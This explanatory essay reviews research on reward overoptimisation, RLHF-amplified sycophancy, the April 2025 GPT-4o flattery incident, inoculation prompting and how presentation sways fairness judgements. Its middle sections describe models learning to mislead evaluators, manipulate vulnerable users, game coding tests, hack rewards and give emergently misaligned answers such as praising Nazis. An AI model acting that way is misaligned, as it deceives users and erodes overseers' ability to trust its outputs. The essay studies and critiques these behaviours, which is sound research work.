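Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 family. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a large reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised for the smaller models' scores while tracking the large model's score, which they called the "gold" reward.

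One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that

gold reward = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at d = α/β it is back where it started. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, followed a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

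Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping it early, but did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on annotators' choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation occurs with this method too, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits it well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

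Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data helps. They proved, for a simplified model of training, that the best possible gain in quality grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If K is too low, training wastes some of the data, and if it is too high, training starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

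Because of the logarithm, extra data helps only a little. In the experiments, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a factor of 500, raised √log M by only about 40%. The formula fitted the results closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. A developer who collects ten times as much data should therefore let the model move only slightly further from its starting point.

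Gao's team and Aouad's both used a large reward model in place of people. This is a serious limitation, because the smaller models were imitating judgements that were correct by definition. Human annotators make mistakes, and a reward model that imitated them perfectly would copy those mistakes. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Agreeing with the user

One such mistake is to prefer answers that agree with you. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when feedback training increases it (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). For a request that contains a false belief, the ideal solution above implies that

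change in the rate of agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the share of answers that agreed with the user before training. The average of e^(r/λ) is m₁ among the answers that agree, m₀ among those that correct the user, and Z among all answers. Training therefore increases agreement whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model gives agreement 1 point and correction 0. Training raises agreement to 40% with λ = 1 and to 65% with λ = 1/2. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, λ = 1 would raise this to just under 3%, so training adds the most percentage points of false agreement where the model was already unsure.

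Training can make a model agree with users more often even when corrections score higher on average. Exponential weighting strongly favours the highest rewards, so a few flattering responses with extremely high scores can outweigh many good corrections. Checking the average reward is therefore not enough to rule out this increase if training is strong.

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the reward to annotators' preferences. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and changed behaviour in every setup. They propose penalising agreement in the reward just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. To apply this penalty, developers would need a reliable way to recognise when a user's belief is false, which is easier for arithmetic than for politics.

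### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the causes.

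OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably added to the sycophancy because they can favour agreeable answers. The company did not publish a test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

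Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for it. Managers gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

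The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and so measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of good advice would probably pass.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B test results look good.

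### Approval without correctness

People can easily see flattery, at least in hindsight, but training for approval may also teach models to hide their mistakes, which would be worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, and asked people to judge their output from before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer about a story and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

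For the stories, one reward model was general, based on the preferences of chatbot users, and another was specific, based on people's judgements of similar answers. Programs earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators tended to write simple tests themselves.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before training | After training |
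|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work as on their work from before training, so they were not being lazy.

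The story results now look much weaker. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. They estimate that this made more than 85% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models did not receive the stories at all, so they had no way to check an argument, and a model trained on their rewards could learn to be persuasive but not to be correct.

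When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They then kept the newer model but truncated its stories and withheld them from the reward model, as the original code had. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but this time it did not fall as the reward rose. The truncation therefore explains why the original models failed to improve, but perhaps not why their accuracy fell.

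*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team that truncation is common in popular training software and that real evaluators often lack time to check a long document. The second point is fair. But the original article presented its setup as ordinary practice and did not mention that the reward models were not given the stories, so readers could not judge how realistic the setup was.

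The critics tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. Their criticism affects the programming result less, although the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. That result is still the better evidence that a model can learn to pass people's checks without doing the task.

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on feedback can reward deception, but they distinguish ordinary users from annotators, whom developers can train and pay to be careful. One of these researchers had already studied feedback from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned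 to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, so a developer who inspected a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

A company might also train a model to win over its audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this for selling products, campaigning for election and writing social media posts about the news. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each real product description, candidate's biography or news article, a model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the winning messages and, in a second version, also to predict the audience's comments.

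After training, the models usually beat their earlier versions. Qwen's posts, for example, won 57.5% of the comparisons, which El and Zou describe as a 7.5% increase in engagement. They then used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to look for harmful content in messages about new products, candidates and events. These are the results for the second version of the training.

| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
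|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation of a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in a post | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in a post | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The article's abstract gives the increases in relative terms, which makes them look larger. The 188.6% rise in disinformation, for example, is Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 in a test set of 1,024. Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by about four in 1,024, which could easily be chance.

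The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different versions of Llama's training. In the version that produced the 6.3% increase, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

Success and deception did not always increase together. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but hardly sold any better, winning 50.5% of comparisons. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training for an audience's approval often makes messages somewhat less honest, but it does not show that a model has to become less honest to win.

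It is unclear how real audiences would respond. El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, and the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to humans, at least for one model and one task. But the participants only read the pitches. Real customers can return a product that does not match its description and warn others in a review, and a rival candidate can point out a false claim. None of this could happen in the simulation, so the models were penalised less for lying than a real seller would be. Some markets have weak checks on lying, though, and the simulation may be more realistic for those.

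### Tests that reward guessing

Developers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) accept that some errors will arise in early training, when a model cannot tell false statements from true ones. They argue that this method of grading helps to explain why the errors persist and models still state falsehoods with confidence.

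Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. If it answers, its expected score is 0.6, and if it says "I don't know", its score is 0. It should therefore guess, and the same would be true if it were only 5% sure. Now suppose the benchmark takes off 3 points for each error. The expected score for answering becomes

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6,

so the model does better to admit that it doesn't know. In general, with a penalty of k points per error, answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is above k/(k + 1). For k = 3 this is three quarters, the same threshold as for the employer who considers a bad hire three times as costly as a missed seller.

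The grading can also change which model ranks first. Suppose two models both answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one guesses and gets a quarter right, while the other abstains.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Model that abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

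A developer who wants to top the usual rankings would choose the first model, although many users would be better off with the second. Kalai and colleagues therefore think adding new tests for false statements is not enough. They want to change how the best-known benchmarks are scored, because developers have a reason to build models that guess as long as those benchmarks reward guessing.

How much this would help depends on how closely developers follow benchmark scores. A benchmark is usually a test, not the training objective, so a company could already train its model to admit uncertainty and accept a lower place in the rankings. The proposal removes a reason not to, but it doesn't teach a model when it is likely to be wrong. A model that is 80% confident on questions it gets right only half the time will keep answering and lose an average of one point per question.

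The right penalty also depends on how the answers will be used. Three points per error may suit questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer could injure a patient. It would suit a mathematician much less if she wanted proof ideas that she could check herself. With a penalty that heavy, a useless model that answered "I don't know" to all 100 questions would score 0 and finish ahead of the model with 70 right answers. Benchmarks could partly avoid this problem by reporting right, wrong and missing answers separately, so that users could apply the penalty that fits their work.

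## How the description of a training task changes what a model learns

Benchmark designers can stop rewarding guesses, but model developers often have to train on examples or rewards they know are flawed. Developers can still choose the request that goes with each example, which affects what the model learns. For example, a program with a security hole is a good answer when a teacher wants a hole for students to find, even though it would be a bad answer to a customer who wanted working software.

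### Insecure code, with and without a reason

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for ordinary help with code, and the answer was code with a security flaw and no warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans, and one advised a user who was tired of their husband to consider hiring a hitman.

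On a set of eight test questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers (harmful or contrary to what its developers intended) 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers used GPT-4o to grade the answers and caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

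Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of model for comparison. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data had asked for code with security flaws, for example to use in teaching. None of the three became misaligned in a way similar to the original insecure-code model. Since the third model saw the same code, the code alone can't explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the intent that the answers seem to show.

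*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect with incorrect advice as well as code. Subtly incorrect advice caused more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice. This would fit an explanation based on intent, because a subtle error is more likely to deceive someone, but the difference was small.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that training on the classroom requests left some misalignment in GPT-4.1. The model again gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when added wording about preparing materials for a class made the questions resemble the training requests. Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero with the same wording. GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with this wording after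 training on the classroom requests, so the requests had prevented nearly all the misalignment in that model.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In October 2025 two teams published a training method based on the same idea. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had worked separately, and both adopted the name *Inoculation Prompting* when they discovered the overlap.

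A developer starts with training examples that show a wanted behaviour together with an unwanted one. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each request, leaves the answers unchanged, and fine-tunes the model on the edited examples. People then use the model without the instruction.

In their first test, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on short maths questions, all answered correctly in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model carried both habits over to unrelated questions. When the training requests included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish half produced a model that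 reliably answered in French.

Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code training examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the model still wrote insecure code. A developer who wanted secure code would therefore need a different instruction or better examples.

Wichers and colleagues tested smaller models on four tasks.

| Task | Unwanted behaviour in the training answers | What the added instruction asked for |
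|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | Passing the visible test without solving the problem | Code that passes only that test |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Giving higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance | Higher scores for those reviews |
| Checking users' maths | Always telling users they are right | Treating the user's solution as correct |
| Replying to opinions on Reddit | Insults | A mean and disrespectful reply |

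Suitable instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four tasks. In the coding task, two of the four instructions produced a model that solved more problems than it had before training, although every training answer was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think these answers still taught the model to follow instructions and write valid code. The method can also help when every training answer is true, as in the maths task. The users in the training examples there were always right, but the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong.

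### Why less remains to be learned

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general habits. In fine-tuning, the model's loss on an example is

−log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x. Treat all Spanish answers as one answer for simplicity, and suppose the model initially has a 1% chance of giving it. The loss on a Spanish example is then 4.6, and training has to change the model a lot to reduce it. If the instruction to speak Spanish raises the chance to 50%, the loss is only 0.7.

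*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) extends this idea to training on rewards. It measures how far the instruction raises an answer's probability before training:

A = log π₀(y | x, with instruction) − log π₀(y | x, without instruction).

In the Spanish example A is 3.9, the difference between the two losses. If the training signal gives the answer a reward r, the part that remains to be learned is

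r − λ × A

where λ is the same penalty as in feedback training. An instruction that makes the behaviour much more likely leaves little for training to add.

This predicts that instructions work better as inoculation the more strongly they produce the unwanted behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found such a relationship in four cases, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat on the coding task, yet they still worked as inoculation. This result may still be consistent with the explanation, because an instruction that raises the chance of cheating from one in a million to one in a thousand has an A of 6.9, but a researcher who reads a few hundred answers will probably see no cheating.

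Developers may also struggle to find instructions that produce the behaviour at all. Many of the instructions in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) failed to do so, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. Of ten rewordings of one instruction, the one that told the model to play a wicked adviser produced the most misalignment.

### Describing reward hacking as acceptable

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Models that learned to exploit flaws in their rewards also became misaligned in other ways. Telling the models during training that this reward hacking was acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Anthropic has said it has started using the method to train its Claude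 models.

The company's researchers also tried ordinary safety training on human feedback. It removed the misalignment from tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The permission reduced misalignment by 75 to 90% when models had the same instruction both while producing an answer and while learning from it. When the researchers instead added the permission to finished answers and fine-tuned a model on them, misalignment persisted, especially in agent tasks.

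The Anthropic researchers propose that models learn from their original training text to associate cheating with bad intentions in general, and that permission to cheat breaks this link. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the method may work less well when the link is stronger, as with insecure code or a Nazi persona. Their evidence is weak because they compare a model's claims about its identity in one experiment with its rate of harmful answers in others.

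*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested inoculation in reinforcement learning on two Qwen models. With the added instruction, both models exploited a flaw in the task nearly 100% of the time during training, but they almost stopped once it was removed. This confirms that the method can suppress reward hacking itself, at least in small models and on one task.

### Does the model respond to the meaning or to a cue?

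Inoculation may work simply because the model learns to misbehave when the added instruction is present, in which case any fixed instruction would do. To test this, researchers have to compare inoculation with training that includes an irrelevant instruction, as well as with ordinary training.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of its answers after ordinary training, 25% after training with "Answer in English" added to every request, and 5% after training with an instruction to misbehave added instead. Having any fixed instruction in training and removing it later accounts for 15 points of the 35-point reduction, and only the other 20 depend on what the instruction means.

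The two original studies made such comparisons and found that the instruction's meaning mattered. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a successful instruction about insecure code but did not mention the errors, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. In Wichers and colleagues' tests, instructions unrelated to the unwanted behaviour also did much worse.

In a more elaborate test, Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" during this second round suppressed Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish directly. Since the name has no natural connection to Spanish, the effect must have come from the link the model learned in the first round. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and the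 researchers could not explain why.

The insecure-code experiment gives another reason to doubt that the instruction is only a cue. Without the "malicious, evil" instruction, the model kept writing insecure code, but most of the broader misalignment disappeared. If the model had only learned to repeat its training behaviour when given the instruction, it should have stopped writing insecure code too. The result is easier to explain if the instruction accounted for the apparent malice in the examples but not for the habit of writing flawed code.

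However, Riché and Warncke's *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) examined seven setups and found that cues matter as well. Fixed, arbitrary instructions could keep a learned behaviour from appearing in requests without them. The wanted behaviour could also become less common once the instruction was gone. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) gives a reason for this loss. If every example of the wanted behaviour comes with the instruction, nothing in the training data shows that the model should behave that way without it. Tan and colleagues had already seen some loss of this kind when the instruction to speak Spanish made GPT-4.1 less likely to learn to use capitals.

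Some earlier results therefore fit either explanation. For example, Tan and colleagues caused emergent misalignment by training a model to express unusual tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The "malicious, evil" instruction reduced the misalignment, which they take as a sign that the model had associated even these harmless answers with malice. But they ran their placebo tests on insecure code, not on the unusual tastes, so a cue could explain at least part of the reduction. The *Countdown-Code* result also fits either explanation.

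It is also unclear whether the model has to learn anything about its situation, such as that exploiting a reward is compatible with being a good assistant when it has permission. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small removable set of model weights. They trained the adapter on the unwanted behaviour, kept it fixed while a second adapter learned from the mixed examples, and then discarded it. The first adapter contains no statement about what is allowed, but the researchers report that it works better than instructions. An explicit reason is therefore not essential, and strengthening the behaviour during training may be enough. The adapter could still act as a cue, because, like an instruction, it is present in training and absent in use.

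The evidence best supports a mixture of the two effects. An instruction's meaning often matters a great deal, but in some experiments part of the benefit comes from the difference between training and test requests. The size of that part probably depends on the model and the data, so a developer can't assume that a model has lost the behaviour just because it doesn't show it in a test without the instruction.

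### Behaviour that returns

Misaligned behaviour can return even when nobody asks for it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with the instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Some of its answers were misaligned, but the same instruction did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect when they told an inoculated model that it wrote secure code.

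In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 training examples whose answers matched Hitler's biography with about 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all required a distinctive answer format, which the researchers also used in their tests. During training they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". It worked in nine of ten training runs, and the table leaves out the tenth.

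| | Trained without the instruction | Inoculated, tested without it | Inoculated, tested with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be Hitler | 31% | Almost none | Nearly 100% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | 11% | 6% | 13% |

Inoculation nearly eliminated the claim in ordinary use but made it far more common when the prompt included the inoculation instruction. In some models, "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back. The results varied widely between training runs. A different inoculation instruction was much safer, because the persona then returned only in response to very similar wording.

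Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word to mark unwanted behaviour at an earlier stage of training, but negating the instruction often still produced misalignment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the model's internal activity under different instructions. The behaviour returned most strongly when this activity resembled that under the training instruction, and this resemblance predicted the return better than similar wording did. These results are correlations from two sizes of Qwen2.5 model, so they do not prove that the internal similarity causes the behaviour to return.

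Two features of Anthropic's training may reduce the problem. One is that the model learned from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they restored that instruction for the general test questions, about 12% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 22% if another model had written them. Similar or opposite instructions caused no misalignment when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers. But training on its own answers did not substantially help Qwen3-32B.

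The other feature is written reasoning in the training answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from another model's trivia answers, restoring the instruction made 18.4% of its answers misaligned. The figure was 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. But most of that drop may have another cause, since deleting the reasoning and keeping the answers that followed it still gave a rate of only 6.3%. All the tests used fine-tuning, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in full reinforcement learning.

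Inoculation can also make a model easier to misuse. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behaviour. Small changes in wording can also weaken its effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement in the maths task, but the instruction was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". Preliminary tests suggested that the protection may also weaken with longer training. Tan and colleagues softened the title of *Inoculation Prompting* between preprint and publication, from saying that the method "can suppress" traits to saying that it "can reduce trait expression".

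### Attempts to close the gap

One remedy is to vary the wording of the instruction during training to make the model less likely to treat a particular phrase as a cue. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that this works. However, *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) finds that a small set of instructions prevents the unwanted behaviour better than a large one. This would be expected if part of the apparent protection comes from a cue, because varied wording makes the cue harder to learn.

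Developers can also show the model where the unwanted behaviour does not belong. *Don't Inoculate Everything* keeps the instruction for examples that contain the unwanted behaviour and adds clean examples with other instructions, split about equally among neutral instructions, unrelated statements, rewordings with the opposite meaning, and direct negations of the original instruction. The model can then learn that "never write in capitals" is no reason to write in capitals, and that the wanted behaviour should appear everywhere. This method requires clean examples, which a developer may lack if every available answer has the same flaw.

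A developer can also repair an inoculated model afterwards. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) restores the instruction and trains the model to answer as it does without the instruction. The researchers tested this on three models and three harmful datasets, using paraphrases as well as the original wording. Gautam and Shah (2026) say in their own summary, in *sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, that it effectively reduces the returning misalignment with few resources. The developer who added the instruction knows what to restore, but a company fine-tuning someone else's model may not.

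## How presentation changes people's judgement of a model and its outputs

Designers can change what people think of a finished model by showing the same results in a different form. To measure this, researchers keep the results fixed, vary the format, labels or explanation, and ask people how fair a model is or which of two models they would use.

### Text and charts

For *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked 80 people online to judge the fairness of models. They described the predictions in text or plotted them on scatterplots, and either showed or hid the true outcomes. The format significantly changed people's judgements, and scatterplots could make a model look less fair than text did. The scenario and the participant's gender and education also affected these judgements. Eighty people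 are too few to separate so many influences, so the study is better evidence that format has an effect than of how large the effect is.

People interpret rating scales differently, and what they say about trust is only weakly related to how they behave, so Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) asked participants to make choices in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*. In their first experiment, 1,326 Americans each made 48 choices between two investment models. One model gave men and women the same return, while the other favoured one sex but had a higher average return. Each participant saw the returns either as text or as bar charts, and invested either for themselves or for a client whose gender they did not know.

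| | Return to men | Return to women | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Biased model | 40% | 80% | 60% |

Participants saw the first two columns but had to work out the average and the size of the bias themselves. They chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when shown text and 34.8% of the time when shown bar charts. This difference of 15 percentage points was slightly larger than the difference between women (48.7%) and men (35.9%).

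Gaba and colleagues think that written numbers make it easier to calculate the gap between men's and women's returns, while a chart draws attention to the tallest bar. Participants' explanations fit this. Those who said they compared the gaps tended to choose the fair model, and people who saw charts were more likely to say they picked the model with the highest returns for their own sex.

People can also choose the fair model out of self-interest. In the pair above, a man investing $100 for himself would earn $50 from the fair model and $40 from the biased one. When people invested for themselves, 17.3% of men and 26.1% of women chose the fair model if the biased one favoured their own sex, compared with 49.6% of men and 68.5% of women if it favoured the other sex. But self-interest cannot explain the difference between text and charts, because text led people to choose the fair model more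 often whichever sex the biased model favoured.

A second experiment with 410 people makes the advantage of text less certain. It compared eight wordings and four chart styles. Changes in phrasing, colour or bar direction made little difference, but this time people chose the fair model slightly more often from charts (42.7%) than from text (41.0%). Gaba and colleagues say the two experiments' percentages are not comparable because the second used only a few of the returns tested in the first. That is reasonable, but it also means that the effect of the format may depend on the numbers shown. The small reversal could easily be chance. The researchers called it statistically significant, but they ran the test on thousands of resampled percentages instead of on the 410 people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

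The second experiment also shows why it isn't always better for more people to choose the fair model. In some pairs, the fair model returned 50% to everyone, while the biased one returned 55% to one sex and 65% to the other. Everyone would earn more from the biased model, yet people chose the fair one 25.7% of the time. Some may have objected to unequal treatment on principle, while others may not have noticed that both groups would earn less. In the first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to choose the fair model, so choosing it doesn't show that someone understood the figures.

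### Warning labels

Designers can also tell people directly that a model is biased. In a third experiment, Gaba and colleagues showed 209 people bar charts comparing two models, some with the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above one of them. Participants chose the fair model 38.0% of the time without a warning and 54.2% of the time when the warning was above the biased model. When the warning was above the fair model, they chose that model 25.4% of the time, although the chart showed that its returns were equal for men and women.

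Participants may have had a sensible reason to believe the false warning, since a chart of average returns leaves out a lot and they may have assumed that the warning's author had checked more than the chart showed. They had no way to ask who wrote it or why. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much weight people give to an unexplained warning than of an inability to read charts. Gaba and colleagues advise designers to use such warnings cautiously, since a mistaken one could do a lot of harm. They did not test reassuring labels, such as "checked for bias", which companies have more reason to use.

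### Decisions by people and by algorithms

Another label tells people whether a person or an algorithm made a decision. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of perceived fairness, 14 of which compared human and algorithmic decisions, with conflicting results. When Helberger and colleagues asked who would make the fairer decision, 54% of respondents said AI and 33% said a human. People also rated algorithms as fairer in a study of university admissions. But in several studies of criminal justice and hiring, they rated human decisions as fairer, mainly because they thought algorithms ignored context and anything hard to quantify.

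Differences in the kind of decision probably explain some of the conflict. In an experiment by Min Kyung Lee, people thought human and algorithmic decisions were equally fair for tasks that need mechanical skills, but thought human decisions were fairer for tasks that need human judgement. The human alternative also matters. Miller and Keiser found that Black Americans rated automated policing decisions as fairer than human ones, but only when the human decision-makers included too few Black people. The effect of a label such as "decided by an algorithm" therefore varies, because people compare the algorithm with whoever they think would otherwise decide.

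The label can also affect how much unfairness people tolerate. A. J. Wang found that people were more willing to accept discriminatory outcomes from an algorithm than from a human. An institution could exploit this by presenting its own policy as a computer's decision, even though its managers chose what the computer would predict.

### What an explanation reveals

Regulators often want institutions to explain automated decisions, partly to increase trust. The studies in Starke and colleagues' review suggest that explanations can make a decision seem more or less fair, depending on what they reveal. For example, explanations made a news recommender seem fairer. In a study of an algorithm that divided resources, explanations made the division seem less fair when they helped people see that it was uneven, and fairer when they helped people see that everyone benefited equally.

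The same decision could produce both effects. Suppose an algorithm gives one flatmate four quick chores and another two slow ones, so that each works for two hours. The division would look unequal if the explanation listed the number of chores, and equal if it listed the hours. The company that writes the explanation can therefore influence how people judge the division without saying anything false.

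Researchers have also compared styles of explanation. A case-based explanation might tell a rejected borrower about a similar applicant who failed to repay. A sensitivity-based one might say that the bank would have approved the loan if the borrower's income had been $5,000 higher. Binns and colleagues found that people who saw several styles rated decisions with case-based explanations as less fair, especially compared with sensitivity-based ones. People who saw only one style gave similar ratings regardless of the style. Since a real borrower usually gets a single explanation, the second result probably better reflects what a bank would see.

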